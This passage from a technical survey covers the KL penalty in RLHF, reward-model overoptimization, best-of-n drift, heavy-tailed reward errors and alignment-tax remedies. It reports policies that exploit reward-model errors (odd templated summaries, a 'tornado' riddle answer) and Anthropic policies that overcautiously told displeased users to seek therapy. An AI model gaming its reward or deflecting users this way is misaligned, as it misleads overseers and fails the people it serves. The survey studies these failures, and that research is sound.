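The same arithmetic applies to the penalty's other purpose, which is to stop the policy from giving the same response every time. Suppose two summaries' scores differ by half a point, so the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 62% of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing that summary rather than the other by about 22,000. The lower-scoring summary practically disappears unless the reference model made it far more likely. A policy trained all the way to this optimum would vary little except among responses with nearly equal scores.

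In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, which may preserve as much variety as the penalty does. The penalty is still useful, since contractors rated InstructGPT-style models poorly when β was zero. But this is not a particular reason to choose a supervised reference, because the part of the penalty that rewards entropy is the same for any reference. The choice of reference determines which responses remain likely alongside the favoured one, and with a pretrained reference some of these would be extra vocabulary exercises.

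Whether variety is worth protecting depends on the task. For their final evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had each model choose the most probable token at every step, so it produced one summary per post, and the variety among its other possible summaries didn't affect the result. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the case for caring only about the best output in tasks like this, but they answer that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw on many samples can improve on it. Developers who want ten different poems could also reward variety directly. The penalty is an easier substitute that preserves whatever variety the reference has.

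### Faults in the supervised model

If the penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, it presumably preserves that model's mistakes as well, and supervised fine-tuning leaves many of them. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice of synonym. The objective also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.

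Removing a mistake that the reward model can detect incurs only a small penalty, because it adds little drift. Suppose the SFT model gives a faulty response 10% of the time. A policy that never gives that response and keeps everything else in proportion drifts by only 0.11 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.002 points at InstructGPT's β.

Faults that the reward model misses are harder to remove. If a summary with an invented detail scores the same as an accurate one, the best policy keeps the two in the SFT model's original proportions, whatever the value of β. InstructGPT still accepted false premises, possibly for a similar reason. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few questions with false premises. If so, the model would not have learned to object from either the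 demonstrations or the rewards.

Starting from the SFT model makes it hard for reinforcement learning to find good answers that the SFT model almost never gives, and changing the reference alone would not fix this. Making a one-in-a-million response certain takes 13.8 nats, a penalty of 0.28 points at a β of 0.02, and a clearly better answer could raise the reward enough to offset that. But the policy has to generate the answer before the reward model can score it. InstructGPT's 256,000 training responses covered about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight responses each, so a one-in-a-million answer to a given prompt would almost certainly never appear. The policy may still learn from other prompts, since they all train the same weights.

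### Abilities lost before reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can weaken a model's abilities. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples in the prompt, while the SFT model trained for 16 passes scored 15.8. If the reference model has lost an ability this way, the penalty does not encourage the policy to recover it, and penalizes any recovery that changes the policy's responses, because that moves the policy away from the reference.

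Ouyang and colleagues mixed 10% pretraining text into the supervised fine-tuning data for the model that became the starting policy and reference. They found that this helped the later reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tried starting from the supervised model and measuring drift from GPT-3, a comparison missing from OpenAI's 2019 work. They raised β to try to recover lost benchmark performance and reported similar results with either reference, but neither fully restored the scores. The test is weak evidence about which reference produces better answers, because it covered benchmarks and the reward model's score but not people's preferences. It is evidence against expecting a pretrained reference to restore what fine-tuning removed. The penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so a better reference doesn't extend it to other prompts.

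### Starting models without demonstrations

Anthropic did something similar without a conventional supervised stage. In work from 2021 and 2022, its researchers wrote a long prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant. A pretrained model given such a prompt tends to continue in the same manner. They then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as with it, a method they called context distillation. The resulting model was the starting point for RLHF and the reference for its KL penalty. The model still learned from human-written examples of good behaviour, but from a handful in a prompt rather than thousands of training targets.

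Stiennon and colleagues had used a related method to get summaries from pretrained models for comparison. They filled the prompt with posts and good summaries, up to about 2,000 tokens, whereas the supervised models worked from the post alone. A pretrained model can therefore be a much better reference with a suitable prompt than without one.

The common rule is to measure drift from the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Korbak and colleagues define the penalty this way, as divergence from the model's initial distribution. However, Shen and colleagues, describing the standard pipeline in 2026, allow the reference to be either a frozen SFT model or the pretrained base model. Using the starting model as the reference guarantees that drift starts at zero. It also keeps the reference close to the responses people compared, provided that those came from the starting model or closely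 related models. Whether the reference can follow instructions depends on what developers did to the model before reinforcement learning.

Once a model can follow instructions, the details of its supervised fine-tuning may not matter much. Ouyang and colleagues tried starting RLHF from models trained for one or two epochs on the demonstrations, with pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the mix. The 10% version did somewhat better in human ratings, but overall the choice seemed to make little difference to the final policies.

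## 2020 to 2024: reward scores against human judgement as distance grows

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper on summarizing Reddit posts, OpenAI's researchers also trained policies at a range of KL coefficients to find out when the reward model's scores would stop being useful. One of these policies ended 250 nats from the supervised model, while the paper's two final policies ended at 14 and 18. The summaries were under 48 tokens long, so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token, which means a typical token was some 180 times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model.

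### What the 250-nat policy wrote

One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the published samples follow the same template, in which someone stubbornly does something, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the writer swears and begs for help. The summaries still give the rough gist of each post, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, but the reward model scored this style far too highly.

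The researchers asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users, then compared the results with the preference rates that the reward model predicted. Light optimisation made labellers like the summaries more. With further optimisation, their preferences fell below the predicted rates, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

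Other tests in the same paper suggest where the odd style came from. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, not requests for advice, and added "What should I do?" at the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34% of the time. It also undervalued brevity. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 64% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The 250-nat policy's long summaries, which end in pleas for help, are consistent with both faults, but that policy was trained against an earlier reward model.

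Selecting summaries by ROUGE, a simpler metric that measures overlap with a human-written summary, stopped improving quality sooner and at a lower level than selecting them with any of the reward models.

### The square root of drift

In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) reported that the reward in Anthropic's training runs rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence. This is the regularity that Korbak and colleagues could not explain.

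Their explanation is for a small change in the policy, of size s. The KL divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so it grows in proportion to s² at first. The reward is at neither a minimum nor a maximum there, because the starting model wasn't trained to maximise it, so it grows in proportion to s. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

The exact formula for the best policy gives the same relation in one simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the best policy at a coefficient of β gains σ²/β in reward and drifts σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

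gain in reward = σ × √(2 × KL).

So 2 nats can buy two standard deviations of reward, 8 nats can buy four, and 18 nats can buy six.

To check whether the proxy reward stayed accurate during training, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained reward models on each. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the reward models from one half and scored the results with those from the other. The two scores agreed early in training and then separated, with the held-out models giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust. This method is much cheaper than asking people, but it misses any fault that both halves share. If the crowdworkers tended to overrate confident answers, reward models trained on either half would too.

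An average drift can also hide very different problems. Some of Anthropic's earlier policies told users to seek therapy whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that these policies were over-optimised for harmlessness and under-trained for helpfulness. In one run, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had little data to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the range.

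The KL penalty had little effect in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the drift usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point difference in reward model score corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### A reward model in place of people

Plotting a detailed curve of quality against distance from the reference model requires measurements at many distances, each based on many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model as the standard of quality. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million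 to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

The researchers fine-tuned a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on InstructGPT's demonstrations, then trained it with PPO against one of the small reward models, the proxy. The gold model also scored the policy's responses, but its scores were not used in training. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The starting model writes n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

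In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α_RL − β_RL × log d);

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α_bon − β_bon × d).

R is the gain over the starting model, and each α and β is a constant fitted to the data. β_RL is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which was zero in these runs.

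The slope of the first formula is α_RL − β_RL × log d − β_RL. It reaches zero, and the gold score peaks, at

d = exp(α_RL / β_RL − 1).

The gold score at the peak is β_RL × d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α_RL / β_RL), where d is 2.7 times its value at the peak and the drift in nats is therefore 7.4 times as large.

Take α_RL = 0.6 and β_RL = 0.2, two round numbers that are illustrative and not Gao and colleagues' fitted values:

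| Drift (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.39 |
| 250 | 15.8 | 0.76 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

This curve is nearly flat at the top, with the gold score within 6% of its peak anywhere from 25 to 100 nats. Developers rarely know where the peak is, so it makes sense to stop training early and risk losing some of the gain, since training too far can leave the policy worse than when it started.

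The location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If β_RL were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 55 to 106 nats and its height would rise from 1.48 to 1.86. In Gao and colleagues' fits, α_RL was about the same for every size of reward model, while β_RL fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A drift limit that suits one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift.

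More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on four times as many gave much better results.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, responses 2 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, and responses 4 points above will be 2 points above. The gain in the proxy score is twice the gain in the gold score, but the gold score never goes down as the proxy score rises.

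Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that differ from the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text after it stops helping. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

That explanation is a reason to collect new comparisons as the policy moves, as Ziegler and colleagues had tried in 2019 and Bai and colleagues did with their latest policies. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with a fresh reward model, the final gold score is β_RL × d × log k higher than after one round. In the example above, a second round would raise the score at 55 nats from 1.48 to 2.50. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every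 round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over repeated rounds.

### The drift of best-of-n

The drift of a best-of-n policy follows from n alone, provided that no two responses tie. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given response. Choosing the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n × u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses is

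KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling stays near the reference model because moving far from it takes so many samples. Choosing the best of 8 samples gives a distance of 1.2 nats, and choosing the best of 512 gives 5.2. Reaching 18 nats, the distance of one of OpenAI's final summarisation policies, would take about 180 million samples per prompt.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they tested it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much less regular. Here are some of the answers their method chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

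| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy, a reward model with only 12 million parameters, scored a tornado far above the correct answer. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is only a rough substitute for human judgement, and if it shares an error with the proxy, a policy that exploits the error will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

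PPO drifted far further than best-of-n before reaching the same gold score, and also drifted further before that score began to fall. A distance of ten nats therefore can't be compared directly between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score. In the earlier summarisation project, human judges rated the two methods' summaries about equally when the average reward was the same.

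One reason is that a policy can drift without gaining any reward. If it started writing "do not" wherever the reference would write "don't", its KL divergence would grow, but its score might not change. The inefficiency probably comes from the training, not from the KL limit itself. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for long outputs, best-of-n comes close to the best possible policy under the same KL limit. Their proof assumes that each token depends on a limited context, that the total reward is a sum of local rewards, and that n grows exponentially with output length.

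### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several different KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher coefficient made the drift level off sooner. But at any drift, the gold score was the same for every coefficient, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping the run early.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference model. This makes sense because the penalty rewards a policy for getting as much proxy reward as possible out of each nat of distance. Nothing in the objective makes the policy choose changes that people would approve of. The gold score didn't rise too, so the penalized runs had a larger gap between the two scores, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

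They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They also didn't know why PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Dropping the penalty and letting training run is still risky, because InstructGPT's contractors disliked the models trained with a coefficient of zero, and an unpenalised run that nobody stops in time will go past the peak.

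Some developers both penalize distance from the reference model and limit it. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write in combinations of styles, such as negative and informal. They used an adaptive KL coefficient and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because they had found that such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

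*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), however, compared Pythia models of several sizes and found that the workable amount of drift differed among them. This fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' finding that the peak hardly depended on policy size, though they tried only two sizes. The 2025 paper also found that drift grew quickly at first and then slowly with a well-tuned penalty, while training with an entropy bonus and no reference controlled it much less reliably. A strict limit on drift holds the policy back when the reference is weak, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes.

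### The same curve in newer models

The 2020 and 2022 numbers come from GPT-3-era models, but the general pattern has also appeared elsewhere. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) studied methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation.

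Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a distance of about 8 nats from the reference model.

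The highest gold score that selection could reach grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results hardly distinguish between the two. The square root of M explained 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M had a clearer advantage. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

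Aouad and colleagues derived this pattern from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. For a policy with a drift of K nats, they proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The drift part of this bound is the square-root relation from Anthropic's runs, now as a ceiling on true reward. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their line might be an upper bound on the reward model's score. The data part limits how much drift is worth having, since beyond roughly log(pM) nats there is no more information about which responses are better.

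A set of 300,000 comparisons would support about 12.6 nats if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, and 5.7 if only one in a thousand were. In both cases, ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. In the first case, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by about a tenth.

PPO runs drift further for the same improvement, so these budgets are a poor guide to them. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and they did not have people judge the results. Their bound also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so it shows when more drift stops helping but not how much harm the extra drift does.

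Another way to allow for a faulty proxy is to favour high scores less strongly. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed a softened best-of-n that picks one of the n responses at random, giving higher-scoring responses a higher probability. Always taking the top response is better when the proxy is accurate, but according to their bounds, an intermediate amount of randomness is better when it isn't.

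### When a small drift is enough to do harm

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose a policy copies the reference 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, it writes a response that the reward model overrates by at least a certain amount. The table shows what this does to the average reward and the drift:

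| Distribution of errors under the reference | Size of the error | Reward added | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.196 |
| Heavy-tailed: chance of an error above c is 1/c³ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Heavy-tailed: chance of an error above c is 1/c³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.034 |

If errors in the reward are normally distributed, exploiting one twice as large doubles the added reward but quadruples the drift, so the penalty soon outweighs the gain. With heavy-tailed errors, an error a thousand times as large adds a thousand times the reward for less than three times the drift. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty in the last row is 0.002 points against a gain of 1,000, even though the policy's responses are no more useful than the reference model's. Raising the coefficient doesn't help, because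 the policy can exploit a still larger error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. They also showed that when the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. To measure the tails of real reward models, they searched for high-scoring text, and the tails looked light. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in practice.

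Light tails clearly don't guarantee safety, because Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall with ordinary reward models. Those runs must have departed from the theory in some other way. Most likely, the proxy's errors depended on the kind of response and grew as the policy moved away from the training data.

Best-of-n is partly protected here because it can't make any response more than n times as probable as it was under the reference model. Under the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, an error above a million occurs once in 10^18 responses from the reference model. Even with n = 8,192, the selected response would have an error that large less than once in 10^14 times.

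### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence misses these cases because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy can make a response a trillion times as likely and add little to its KL, as long as it still writes that response rarely. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = average of [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1, over responses y drawn from the policy.

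Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to bound the true reward of a policy trained on an imperfect proxy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the reference's own behaviour. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has the same average and spread. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), no policy can raise the average error above √χ², so

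true reward ≥ [ proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ] / r.

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a proxy reward of 2 and a χ² of 4 has a true reward of at least 1. If its χ² were 25, the bound would be −1.25, and the policy could be worse than the reference. The bound requires a finite spread but not light tails. In the last row of the table above, the policy gains 1,000 points, but √χ² is about a million.

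But chi-squared divergence is also very large for policies that work well. It is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so over whole responses, a policy 18 nats from its reference has a χ² of at least 65 million. OpenAI's smaller final summarisation policy had drifted that far, and people preferred its summaries to those of Reddit users more often than not. The bound could not have shown that this policy was better than its reference unless the correlation had been almost perfect.

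## 2022 to 2024: which general abilities RLHF cost, and what restored them

OpenAI's RLHF models scored worse than GPT-3 on several academic benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and wanted to keep it low, because a high tax gives people a reason to use a more capable but unaligned model. The loss is separate from over-optimisation, because the models had still improved on customers' prompts, where contractors clearly preferred their answers to GPT-3's.

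### InstructGPT's benchmark scores

The table compares four models, each with 175 billion parameters. The PPO model was trained with reinforcement learning and the usual KL penalty, and the PPO-ptx model also trained on pretraining text during that stage. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved questions.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
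| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

SQuADv2, like DROP, consists of questions about passages. Both use F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a paragraph, and in RTE it decides whether a passage supports a conclusion.

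The PPO model scored 14 points below the SFT model on SQuADv2 and 13 points below it on translation, but gained 13 points on RTE. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With six sample questions and answers in the prompt, 75% of the PPO model's answers on it were both true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. Averaging the results of all these tests would hide most of the losses, because the gains would offset them.

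Some of the loss may be due to answer style. For a DROP question about which age group in a city was the second largest, the correct answer is "25 to 44". The reply "People aged 25 to 44 were second" is just as correct but gets an F1 of only 60, because only three of its seven words match. A model trained to answer customers probably writes more replies like this. When the prompt included examples, which show the short form, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3 on DROP. The PPO model was still about 8 points behind, so style is a less convincing explanation for its loss.

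A model can also score lower on translation and still be useful in French. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, the PPO-ptx model wrote one in French, while GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. The same request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English about a "groda", the Swedish word for frog. OpenAI picked these prompts to show that the model could follow instructions in other languages.

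### How much the supervised stage had already cost

Two 2026 papers measure the alignment tax from different starting points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures the drop in scores from the pretrained model, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* measures it from the reference model. The PPO-ptx model's tax on DROP without examples is 12.3 points by the first definition and 0.6 by the second, if the SFT column is used for the reference model.

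The SFT model has already lost 12 of the 14 points that the PPO model loses on DROP without examples, 7 of the 21 on SQuADv2, and 2 of the 15 on translation. A policy that stayed very close to this SFT model would keep its losses.

However, the reference was a different model, with less supervised training and some pretraining text mixed in. The benchmark table doesn't include it, but results at 1.3 billion parameters suggest that it had lost less ability than the SFT model. On SQuADv2 without examples, the SFT model scored 36.9 and the PPO policy scored 45.4. The policy probably scored higher because its starting model had never lost that reading comprehension, rather than because reinforcement learning on customers' prompts taught it.

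In a longer PPO-ptx run at the same size, the policy initially scored higher than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, then fell slightly below it. Supervised fine-tuning therefore need not lower scores on these tests much, if developers keep it short and include some pretraining text.

### Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

PPO-ptx adds a third term to the training objective:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text under the policy.

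In each update, the software computes one gradient from the scored responses and another from passages of GPT-3's pretraining data. It multiplies the second by γ, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 27.8, and adds the result to the first. They used eight pretraining passages for every response, about two million in all.

The new term is equivalent to a second KL penalty with the order reversed, because

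average log-probability of pretraining text = −KL(pretraining text ‖ policy) − entropy of pretraining text,

and the entropy doesn't depend on the policy. The average here runs over the pretraining data, not over the policy's own responses. If the policy starts giving low probability to ordinary French sentences, the term falls as soon as French passages come up in the data. This happens even if no customer ever writes in French.

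For the 175-billion-parameter model without examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining text recovered 78% of the gap between PPO and GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. With examples, it recovered 74% on DROP and the whole gap on SQuADv2. The contrast is even sharper in the smaller models, where mixing made almost no difference to SQuADv2 scores without examples but added 10 or 11 points with them. Pretraining text seems to have preserved the ability to answer the questions better than the tendency to give short answers without examples.

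The pretraining mix had little effect on contractors' preferences, though a higher γ lowered the reward model's score. The main drawback was that training took twice as long. With only four passages per response, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text during training. Using 32 passages gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but took several times as long. Even so, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run needed less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

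### Why raising β did not work as well

Raising β would avoid this effort, but Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. They tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the pretrained model as the reference and no pretraining mix, raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times their usual value. Performance did not fully recover on either SQuADv2 or DROP, and the reward model's score fell substantially.

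At a β of 2.0, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by only 1.65 under the optimal policy. A policy trained to that optimum would stay very close to the pretrained model on the training prompts. The benchmark scores still didn't recover, which suggests that the penalty's strength was not the main problem. OpenAI applied the penalty only on customers' prompts, few of which resembled the benchmarks. In its breakdown of those prompts, 2.6% asked for an answer based on supplied text, and translation had no category of its own. More than 96% of the data was in English.

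Suppose that 1% of the training prompts ask for a translation, and that the policy drifts 50 nats on those and 5 nats on the rest, for an average of 5.45 nats. At a β of 0.02, the extra 45 nats on translations add only 0.009 points to the average penalty. If none of the prompts ask for a translation, drift on translations adds nothing. Raising β increases the penalty for drift on every prompt, so most of the added penalty falls on the 99% of responses that people wanted the model to change.

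The KL penalty was still useful because it limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model, which training on pretraining text does not do. In a separate test with pretraining text mixed in, contractors gave the best ratings to models trained with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor at 0, where there was no penalty, and at 2, where the policy had little room to improve on its reference.

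### Qwen's milder losses

The KL penalty worked better for Alibaba's researchers. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained their first Qwen chat models with PPO and a β of 0.04. They report in *Qwen Technical Report* that the penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, including tests of common sense and of reading comprehension, where InstructGPT had one of its largest losses.

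The Qwen team limited this finding to "this specific reward model" and gave no scores. The reward model determines how training changes the policy, so one that rewards short, exact answers would probably lower reading-test scores less than one that rewards long explanations. Qwen's pretraining data also included instructions and answers, which may have made those skills harder to lose. The β of 0.04 doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI had tried much higher values and the two teams scaled their rewards differently.

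Code and mathematics may be more fragile because one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get a ten-step calculation right about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 74%.

The Qwen team also used pretraining text during reinforcement learning and found that it was effective only when there was much more of it than PPO data. Giving it too much weight interfered with learning from the reward model, while giving it too little barely reduced the loss of general abilities.

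### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Many developers can't use this remedy because they build on models whose pretraining data is not public. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several alternatives, most of which don't need that data. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then aligned it using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

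The researchers mainly used rejection sampling fine-tuning. Each round applied best-of-32 sampling to 2,048 prompts and trained the model on the chosen responses. They also tested PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured the tax relative to the supervised fine-tuned model, so it excludes losses from supervised fine-tuning itself.

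As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Stopping early would therefore have helped all three scores, but the reward would have been lower.

The other remedies involve a similar trade:

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training before the losses grow |
| Weight penalty | Penalizes changes to the model's weights |
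| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Restricts each update to a small set of added parameters |
| Distillation | Penalizes differences from the starting model's output probabilities |
| Moving average | Averages weights over the course of training |
| Weight averaging | Mixes the weights from before and after RLHF once training is over |

Lin and colleagues varied the strength of each remedy and plotted benchmark scores against reward. Each remedy's frontier shows the best benchmark score it can reach at a given reward. Every remedy reduced the drop in benchmark scores but gave up some reward, and weight averaging had a better frontier than nearly all the others.

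The method is very simple. For every weight in the network,

averaged weight = α × weight after RLHF + (1 − α) × weight before RLHF.

If a weight was 0.30 before RLHF and 0.40 after, an α of 0.5 gives 0.35. This requires no further training, so a developer with the two saved models can try many values of α with little compute.

In the PPO experiments, Lin and colleagues compared averaging against KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A higher coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging retained much more ability for the same reward. This tests the reference penalty more directly than OpenAI's experiments did, because the reference was the model that training started from. But it covers only three coefficients and one small model.

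They also tried mixing in pretraining text, much as PPO-ptx does. This beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. The replayed text was about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so it may have contained too little of what some tasks need. OpenAI had chosen its γ using SQuADv2 and DROP, both reading tests, so its mix may have looked more generally effective than it was.

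### Why averaging works

Averaging moves the whole network back toward its earlier state, so it can protect skills that aren't needed for the training prompts. That can't be the full explanation, because a penalty on weight changes also applies to the whole network, yet it gave a worse trade-off between reward and general abilities.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that the averaged model can use both sets. They analysed a simplified classifier in which each feature is unreliable in the same way. If two models each use n features and share m of them, and their tasks have the same set of possible answers, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

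2n² / (n + m)

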